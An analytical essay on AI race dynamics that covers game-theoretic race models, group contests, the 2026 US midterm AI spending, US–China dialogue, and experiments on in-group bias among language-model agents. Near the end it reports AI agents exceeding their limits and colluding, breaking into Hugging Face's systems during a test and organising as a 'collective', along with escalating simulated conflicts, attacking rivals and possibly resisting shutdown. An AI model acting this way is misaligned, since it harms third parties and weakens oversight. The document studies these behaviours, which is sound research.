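Ordinary firms compete mostly by making something customers want. AI developers do this too, but a developer that hurries might also cause a disaster that harms its rivals and everybody else. The best-known models of the AI race treat each company or state as a single player. But companies and states contain people who disagree, change employers and gain different amounts from a win, so free-riding, loyalty and spite could change the models' predictions.

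### Races between single players

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If nobody knows any team's capability, each team chooses

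s = μ/(en),

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With three teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 67%. Halving e reduces it to 33%, and removing one team reduces it to 50%.

Enmity is a slightly misleading name for e. Shareholders who would earn nothing after either a rival's success or a disaster have an e of 1, even if they wish the rival no harm. If spite made them prefer a disaster to the rival's success, their e would be above 1, but Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case.

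Anything that gives the losers a stake in the winner's success lowers e. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model and gives a formula for each team's expected payoff. In the three-team example, halving e raises that payoff from 0.11 to 0.44, partly because the race is safer and partly because losing is less bad.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds a form of selection, in which developers copy those who do well. Two developers race through a series of steps. One that ignores safety moves v times as fast but loses everything with probability q. The faster developer takes the prize, and they split it if they tie. When the prize is large and close, everyone does better if all are safe than if all are unsafe, provided q is above 1 − 1/v. But an unsafe developer can take the whole prize from a safe one, so safe habits spread only if q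 is above 1 − 1/(3v). If ignoring safety makes development 1.5 times as fast, imitation therefore favours unsafe habits when q is between 33% and 78%, even though all developers would do better if everyone were safe.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which three developers each decide how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, but keeps all of the improvement in its own chance of commercial leadership. Racing takes the developers through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. The 75% comes from a scenario rather than evidence. If the chance under racing is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it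 to about 4%.

The 18-month race is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer could do better by changing only its own speed. Developers could therefore race at a disastrous speed without any overspending, loyalty or spite. But the model cannot rule out these motives, because Gan assumes a speed and then sets the strength of the commercial contest so that the developers choose it. If real developers moved that fast partly because they disliked their rivals, this method would attribute the effect of that dislike to commercial incentives.

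### When each contestant is a group

None of these models includes the people inside a contestant, so their effects have to be inferred.

Free-riding could make the race either calmer or more dangerous. Long hours tire only the person who works them but help the whole company win, so a company whose employees shirk will develop AI more slowly. An engineer who delays a launch may likewise damage her career, while everyone, including people at rival companies, benefits from the lower risk, so the danger rises if employees leave caution to others. Companies can pay, promote and dismiss people, so they can probably prevent much of the shirking that slows them down, but they have less reason to reward caution. To the extent that managers succeed, a company already works at something like the coordinated level, and treating it as one player is a reasonable approximation.

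Loyalty raises effort in a lottery contest, where only the contributor bears the burden of her effort. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, hurrying raises the chance of a disaster that would also harm a member's colleagues. If she gives each of her m − 1 colleagues a weight of a, and they have the same payoffs as she does, loyalty multiplies the value of a win, of a rival's win and of a disaster by the same amount, 1 + a(m − 1). This leaves e unchanged, so she wants the same level of safety as before, though loyalty might make her work longer hours.

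Spite does reduce safety. In a race between two teams with μ = 1, where the losing team gets nothing, suppose members give the rival team's payoff a weight of −0.2 and their own team's a weight of 1. Then e rises from 1 to 1.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 58%. Members who valued both teams' payoffs equally would have an e of zero and choose full safety.

A company's choice could also depend on who inside it makes the decisions. A founder whose fortune depends on one company may have an e close to 1, while an engineer who could take a job with the winner might have an e of 0.3. With three teams and μ = 1, founders with an e of 1 would accept a 67% chance of disaster and such engineers would accept none. These values of e are invented for illustration.

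*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. Participants played in pairs, and each unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps forward instead of one but increased their own risk of a setback. They did not play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, contrary to the researchers' prediction, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis, people were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind also made them less safe is weaker, since the effect was statistically significant only when the analysis included each person's first choice (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 without it). Participants had no team-mates, so the experiment cannot show how loyalty to a group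 affects these choices.

The table applies the terms of a group contest to three current rivalries. The classification is an interpretation, and researchers have not measured most of what it describes.

| | Developers | Political funds | States and their allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Executives, employees and investors | Donors | Governments and companies |
| Prize | Commercial leadership | A favourable law | A technological lead or a shared standard |
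| Sharing rule | Shareholdings and pay | Everyone the law favours benefits | Partly public, partly in proportion to sales or patents |
| Talk between rivals | Public pledges and an accord | None reported | Official dialogue |
| What could spread | Safety habits, by copying | Politicians' positions on AI | Policies, by copying |

### Paying for a favourable law

The political funds fit the definition of a group contest best of the three, because campaign advertising mostly changes who wins. Two networks spent heavily on the November 2026 American midterm elections. Leading the Future wanted light federal regulation, while Public First wanted stricter rules. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, a central dispute was whether Congress should create a single national system that overrides state laws.

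Such a law would be a public-good prize, since a company that wanted fewer rules would benefit from it whether or not it had donated. Donations were very uneven, which the basic model allows. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave Leading the Future's side 25 million dollars, while the AI search company Perplexity gave 100,000. On the other side, Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic supplied half of the 80 million dollars that Public First Action had raised. Free-riding could explain much of this unevenness, but so could unequal stakes.

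NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts spending at more than 63 million dollars for Public First and at least 54 million for Leading the Future. If the whole campaign had been one lottery contest, a self-interested donor would have been willing to bring Leading the Future's total to 54 million if a win was worth

(54 + 63)² / 63 ≈ **217 million dollars**

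to that donor alone. The figure for Public First is 254 million. Both are plausible for people or companies with billions of dollars at stake in AI, so the totals are not evidence of overspending. This is only a rough calculation, because the money went to dozens of separate races and winning a seat does not guarantee a law. Leading the Future spent over 2 million dollars supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, for example, and he then came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed.

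The fiercest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, but he lost his primary. Spending to defeat one politician also warns others, even if it may look like spite. Leading the Future borrowed its strategy from the cryptocurrency industry, and HR NEWS describes that strategy as punishing opponents and giving money to possible allies in both parties.

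Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning*, report that both networks then largely stopped supporting candidates directly in general elections. This is easier to explain as calculation than as a lasting wish to hurt the other side. Leading the Future thought money had more effect in primaries, and support from the AI industry had become unpopular with voters.

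Brockman had planned to give another 25 million dollars but decided not to after many OpenAI employees objected. Talk within groups usually raised spending in laboratory experiments, but here staff pressure lowered it, presumably because many employees did not want the prize. A law that benefits a company's owners may look harmful to its employees, so it would be a mistake to count OpenAI as one member of the coalition.

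Any selection here probably acts on politicians, who may change their positions after seeing a colleague lose. Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's (41 of 48, compared with 10 of 17), but many of them were in safe seats, so the totals are weak evidence of the money's effect. Politicians also faced pressure from voters who were wary of AI. In an exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit's source that members of Congress would fear those voters more than pro-AI spending.

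### Alliances over chips and standards

When states form a coalition, each government must also deal with its own companies. Suppose the United States and several allies agree to stop selling advanced chips to China. Any lead this creates benefits all of them, including an ally that keeps selling. China would need only one willing supplier, so the restriction would be little stronger than the controls of the most permissive ally. But unlike a group member in a weakest-effort contest, an ally that keeps selling earns money from it, so it is still tempted to free-ride unless the other allies compensate it for stopping or punish it for selling.

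A shared technical standard would divide its benefits differently. Every member might gain from using it, but members whose companies own the patents would gain more. That resembles proportional sharing, which makes team-mates compete with each other. Both arguments come from the models, not from observations of how these governments behave.

Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams. A close race is therefore dangerous, and chip controls that widen the lead could make it safer. But if the controls doubled both the lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity, from 0.5 to 1, safety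 would stay at 0.4.

In Konrad and Morath's theory, predicted conflict spending depends heavily on who counts as a player. Two rival states each spend twice the Nash level if each state is a single player, but only 0.05% more than the Nash level if each side consists of 1,000 people whose individual success determines which behaviour spreads. Neither the United States nor China is likely to disappear, so selection on whole states would have to work through states copying each other.

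Governments may also find it hard to create loyalty by pointing to a foreign rival. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the message "beat China" did not resonate with voters in places where it needed to. This is one person's impression after an election that many issues affected, but it is a reason not to assume that citizens share their leaders' sense of rivalry.

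### Pledges, accords and dialogue

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow frontier AI. The signatories included employees of competing developers, who evidently did not see the other companies only as opponents. Their motives are unclear from the letter, since a common slowdown would appeal both to someone who cares about everybody and to someone who wants her own company to be safe without falling behind.

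In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the heads of several rival developers voiced support. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two self-interested firms choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and the danger increases as the more capable AI gets further ahead of safety. When the danger is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting restraint between firms that start level is not. Mutual restraint replaces permanent racing as an equilibrium when the danger is high. In between, both are possible, so public statements such as a pledge to slow down could help by changing what each firm expects the other to do.

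Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond when they see a rival speed up, so transparency can help sustain restraint. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take greater risks when they know more about capabilities, but in their model teams choose a level of safety only once and cannot respond to a rival's choice.

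On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, they promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not limit the speed of development, so in Gan's model the reward for being faster stays the same. In that model, if audits made every developer raise its safety effort from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the developers would race faster in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

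A pledge by one developer would also have a limited effect. If it cut its capability research to almost nothing, its two rivals would reduce theirs from 50% of computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what a rule binding all three would achieve. However, company leaders may be better able to keep a truce than the leaders in laboratory contests. An executive who agrees to limit research can control the company's computers, while followers in the laboratory could spend whatever they liked.

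Customers may be worse off if developers agree to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect the profits of established firms, and Gan notes that regular meetings between competitors may raise antitrust concerns.

The United States and China also agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to create a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

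The incident channel might reduce conflict that comes from fear, though it does not limit spending or speed. If an AI agent accidentally broke into a foreign hospital's computers, a prompt warning could keep that country's government from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. A company that reports an accident bears the embarrassment, while everyone shares the benefit. Competition may make it harder both to get these reports and to share them with the rival government. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and hinders cooperation between the two countries on safety research.

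### Reasons to doubt the comparison

AI developers spend much of their money on data centres and research that produce services people buy, so not all of a company's budget counts as conflict spending. Showing that developers overspend would also require estimating the Nash equilibrium level of spending, which depends on profits and risks that nobody knows well.

Companies probably care more about profit than about relative standing. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm gains more from its own progress than it loses from equal progress by its rival, so both earn more when they advance together. A competitor that cared only about being ahead would gain nothing from equal progress. The assumption is natural for a growing market, though it is not a measurement, and it gives firms less reason for out-group spite.

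Selection on whole companies is also likely to be weak. If each of three developers acted as a single player and selection favoured success relative to the other two, effort would settle 50% above the Nash equilibrium level, but only after many rounds in which losers disappeared or copied winners. Few leading developers have disappeared. Copying may spread practices faster, as Han and colleagues assume, but their calculations use a population of 100 developers, far more than compete at the frontier.

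No study appears to have measured out-group spite among AI developers. Hostile remarks by executives are poor evidence of it, since they may be meant to attract investors or staff. A better test would offer employees of competing developers two ways to help their own company's staff, one that harms the rival's staff and one that doesn't. If they avoided the harmful option, as most people in similar experiments have done, spite would be an unlikely reason for the race. Executives would also need to take part, because they may have more to gain from winning and more say over how fast their companies move.

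## Teams of AI agents in competition

Executives are hard to recruit for experiments, but researchers can run thousands of games between AI agents. An agent here is a program that uses a language model, a system trained to continue text, to choose actions such as sending a message or spending points. Developers often have several agents work together, and one user's team may have to compete with another's.

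AI agents could become loyal to a team because they imitate human text, because they share a reward during training, or because users keep some models and drop others. In each case, something different corresponds to the altruism weight a and the spite weight s in Konrad and Morath's formula.

### Learning "us" and "them" from text

People tend to write more kindly about "us" than about "them", and a model that imitates their writing may do the same. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models each write roughly 2,000 sentences, half beginning "We are" and half "They are". Another program then classified the sentences as positive, neutral or negative.

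The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". If half of the "They are" sentences were positive, about 66% of the "We are" sentences would be. In web text of the kind used to train models, the odds were 68% higher for positive "We are" sentences and 69% higher for negative "They are" sentences.

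Hu and colleagues also trained some of the older models further on tweets by American Democrats and Republicans. The odds of a negative sentence after "They are" rose from 1.8 times the odds after "We are" to 6.5 times. When they removed positive sentences about "us" and negative ones about "them" from the tweets, the bias of the one model they tested fell back to roughly its original level or below. The training that companies use to make models follow instructions also reduced hostility.

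The text gives the model associations but doesn't set a or s directly, so researchers have to infer these weights from what an agent does. The "we" in these sentences also usually refers to a group of people, not a team of agents. All 56 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

### Do current models favour a label?

*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 OpenAI models and three of Anthropic's Claude models. In the main experiments, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names, such as Blue and Gold. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. Each agent then made a series of single decisions, some with a record of the earlier rounds and some without. In one version of the task, the agent had to give away all the points, and in the other it could keep some.

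Chen also replaced the real record with invented ones in which an agent's group had favoured either itself or the other group. The table shows how many more points agents gave to their own group than to the other. The column "Added by the real record" shows how much the agents' own earlier rounds increased this difference.

| Model | Label only, giving is free | Label only, giving is costly | Added by the real record, giving is costly | Invented record: group favours itself | Invented record: group favours the others |
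|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 9.0 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 7.2 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5.6 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 5.7 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −3.2 |

Not all current models favour their own group on the basis of a label alone. GPT-5.6 Terra did so very strongly when favouritism required no sacrifice, but the newest models showed no such bias. Astra and Sonnet did favour their own group after reading that its members had done so. They had seemed impartial in live play because every agent started by dividing its points equally, which gave the others an equal division to copy.

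Fixed weights describe this behaviour poorly. An agent that values each point equally should give a point to a group-mate only if a is above 1, but after ten rounds most models kept fewer than three of their ten points. The same models favoured outsiders after reading a different record. Chen concludes that the agents conform to what they have seen their group do. The larger models also gave more to a generous outsider than to a stingy group-mate, while the four smallest OpenAI models still favoured the group-mate.

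The experiment cannot show spite, because agents could withhold points from outsiders but not take any away. The size of the effects depended on the task's wording. Rewriting the task in plain prose removed the effect of the record in GPT-4.1 mini, but the effect remained in nine stronger models under every wording.

An attack by the other group had no consistent effect on agents' favouritism towards their own group, whereas people exposed to conflict usually help their own group more. When agents could give up three of their ten points to leave a group under attack, and a neutral third group was available, every agent running GPT-4.1, GPT-4o or Astra left. Betrayal by members of their own group made most models keep their points, but favouritism largely recovered when the rest of the group criticised the culprits. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism was later 2.3 points if nobody responded to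 the betrayal, 6.1 after an apology and 9.3 after a public reprimand.

Labels can also disrupt a team that has no rival. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which between 9 and 25 agents running different models had to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. Factions appeared in all 24 experiments where agents could see labels naming each other's model family, and in none of the 12 without labels. The factions followed the labels even when the researchers had shuffled the labels, so similarity between the models was not the cause. Labelled groups used 55% more text on average to reach a decision, and their success rate fell from 96% to 81%.

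These results are compatible with Chen's, because individual agents lost nothing by favouring a label here either. The agents may not have been loyal to their label. With no correct leader to find, they may have used a shared label because it was an obvious way to choose. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding the labels from agents, since the system's operator can still keep a record of them.

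Group identity can also affect what agents believe. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents invented identities and found that the agents accepted wrong answers much more often from agents with similar identities than from those with dissimilar ones.

### Training on a team's reward

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A designer can write loyalty directly into that reward. An early example is OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight each other. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called "team spirit", τ, which mixes a player's own reward ρ with the team's average:

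reward = (1 − τ) · ρ + τ · (team average).

A player's own reward makes up a fifth of that average. Dividing the weight on a team-mate's reward by the weight on the player's own gives

a = τ / (5 − 4τ).

At τ = 0.5, a is therefore only 0.17, and at τ = 1 it is 1. OpenAI wanted full team spirit in the end, but used lower values early in training because they gave players clearer feedback on their own actions.

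The next table applies such rewards to the lottery contest between teams of five, with a public-good prize. We assume that each agent learns to maximise its reward exactly.

| What the agent's reward measures | a | s | Team's spending as a multiple of the Nash level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own payoff | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half its own payoff, half the team's average | 0.17 | 0 | 1.7 |
| The team's average | 1 | 0 | 5 |
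| The team's average minus the rivals' average | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The average of all ten agents | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A designer can unintentionally create spite by rewarding a team for its lead over rivals. A shared reward produces parochialism only if it excludes rivals. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) describes a common form of altruism that mixes an agent's own reward with the average for all agents. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent has one altruism level, between −1 and 1, towards everyone it meets, so it cannot be kind to team-mates and hostile to rivals at the same time.

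It is less clear whether agents trained on a relative score remain more aggressive in other settings. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists this as a question research has largely left unanswered.

### Selection by users and developers

Training changes a single model, but people also choose which models to use, copy or withdraw. Hammond and colleagues compare these choices to natural selection. Citing Konrad and Morath's work on human evolution, they warn that choosing systems for their performance relative to others could favour traits such as aggression and spite towards outsiders.

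People's selection rule takes the place of the two weights. Suppose users replace whole teams, so no member can get ahead of its team-mates by shirking. If users keep the teams with the highest total payoff, selection favours the coordinated level of spending, as if a were 1 and s were 0. If they compare each of N teams with the average of the others, the stable level is N/(N − 1) times the coordinated level, which is 11% higher with ten teams and twice as high with two. In the earlier example of four against four, the two teams would together spend 400 to win a prize worth 400.

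Reinforcement-learning researchers have also used selection between groups to choose agents' rewards, as in Wang and colleagues' *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018). Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment on language models by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, in which later generations of agents could inherit successful strategies. Cooperation stayed at around 80 to 90% among Claude agents, started at about 70% and fell among GPT-4 agents, and was often below 60% among Gemini agents. These models are now old, and the experiment tested cooperation within a population, not loyalty to one team against another.

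### Two teams in a tournament

Tonini and Galke (2025), in *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents*, came closer to a group contest. They based their experiment on the theory of Efferson and colleagues that repeated dealings and group competition together produce cooperation. Six agents running the same small model played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Each player received 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, it got nothing and the other got 5.

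| Condition | Score the agent had to maximise | Cooperation, Qwen3 | Cooperation, Phi-4 | Cooperation, Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No teams | Its own | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Two teams of three, playing only rivals | Its team's | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Two teams of three, playing everyone | Both | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Tonini and Galke conclude that the combination raises cooperation in Qwen3 and Phi-4, mostly between team-mates. They suggest that Cogito did not fit the pattern because it understood the game less well.

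But the instructions may explain the result without any loyalty among the agents. If a team-mate cooperates, cooperating too earns the team 6 points instead of 5. If the team-mate defects, cooperating earns the team 5 instead of 2. An agent told to raise its team's score should therefore always cooperate with team-mates, and it met team-mates only in the third condition.

In that condition, Qwen3 and Phi-4 also cooperated more in the first round of a match, when agents did not know whom they were playing. Tonini and Galke see this as support for the theory. However, 40% of the matches were between team-mates, so an unknown opponent might well have been a team-mate. The uncertainty ranges for the first-round results also overlapped with those for play without teams.

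Other experiments study competition between individual agents, where instructions also matter. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), debating agents became boastful and aggressive when a prompt told them to compete, but showed little of this behavior without that instruction. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that agents tended to cooperate instead of settling at the Nash equilibrium when they had several rounds and both sides could gain. If they cooperated in the same way in a contest over a fixed prize, they would spend less than the Nash level, whereas students usually spend more.

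However, agents do not always show restraint. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 military simulation in which agents controlled eight countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts, even from a neutral start.

In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), an agent instructed to put its own survival and reproduction first attacked another agent with the same instructions because it saw that agent as its closest competitor. A coalition of cooperative agents later killed the attacker. This happened in a single run, but it resembles the pattern in which selection on relative success discourages loyalty when group-mates are the main competitors.

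No one appears to have published an experiment in which teams of language-model agents spend resources in a lottery contest. *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) quotes earlier researchers who noted that their groups of two or three agents were too small for studying coalitions. A good test would give agents the same instructions with and without a rival team, and a harmless way to help their own team.

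### From words and games to real conduct

Hostile words are a poor guide to what agents will do. In the simulated conflicts of *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), threats and earlier hostile acts predicted agents' later bias towards their own group, but hateful language did not. In Chen's experiments, some models that never said they would leave a group under attack often paid to leave when they could.

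Evidence from outside controlled games is scarce. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Caticha, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents had separate tasks but used shared infrastructure as a message board, where they exchanged discoveries, divided up the work, adopted one another's goals and sometimes called themselves a "collective". Del Giudice and colleagues mention what appears to be the same incident, and report that roughly 700 of about 1,200 agents organised themselves on a shared message board.

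Agents can therefore form a team without being assigned to one. But the incident is weak evidence of loyalty, because an agent could have joined to use the others' discoveries for its own task. It is not evidence of spite either, since Hugging Face was a target, not a rival team. It also began in a company's test, so it does not show how agents behave in ordinary use.

Testing agents one at a time may not reveal how a large group will behave. Caticha and colleagues simulated 100 simple learning agents, some of which overestimated how much they agreed with their own group and underestimated how much they agreed with the other. Depending on how strong and how common this bias was, the agents either split into camps unrelated to their assigned groups or came to distrust the other group. When the bias was very strong, whom the agents trusted depended on group membership even where their opinions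 did not.

### Where the evolutionary models fit badly

In Choi and Bowles's model, fighters do worse than group-mates who stay at home. If a team consists of copies of one agent with the same instructions, selection may have no such difference to act on. All the inherited variation would then be between teams, and under Bowles's formula altruism could spread however much it disadvantaged the individual.

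But the rival team may also consist of copies of the same model, as in Tonini and Galke's tournament. If running the same model counted as kinship, an agent would be as closely related to its rivals as to its team-mates. Hammond and colleagues also discuss the idea that an agent might expect a similar opponent to make the same choice it does. In a lottery contest, an agent that expected everyone to match its spending would expect the same chance of winning as everyone else, however much it spent, so it would do best to spend nothing.

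Agents may also have no stake in surviving. The fighters in Choi and Bowles's model risk their lives, but when an agent's run ends, its developer can start the same model again. Even the losses in these games are partly nominal, because Chen's agents could not use the points they kept to get anything they needed. An agent has not necessarily inherited a wish to survive, though it may still act to avoid shutdown if that helps it finish a task.

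People can change AI agents far faster than natural selection changes animals. A user can alter an agent's goal with one sentence, and a developer who notices spite can retrain the model. But a harmful habit could spread just as quickly, reaching many copies before anyone notices. Selection for spite seems most likely where customers buy agents to beat other people's agents, as in financial trading, and rank them by how far ahead they finish. A customer who wants working software has little reason to choose an agent for its hostility to other teams.
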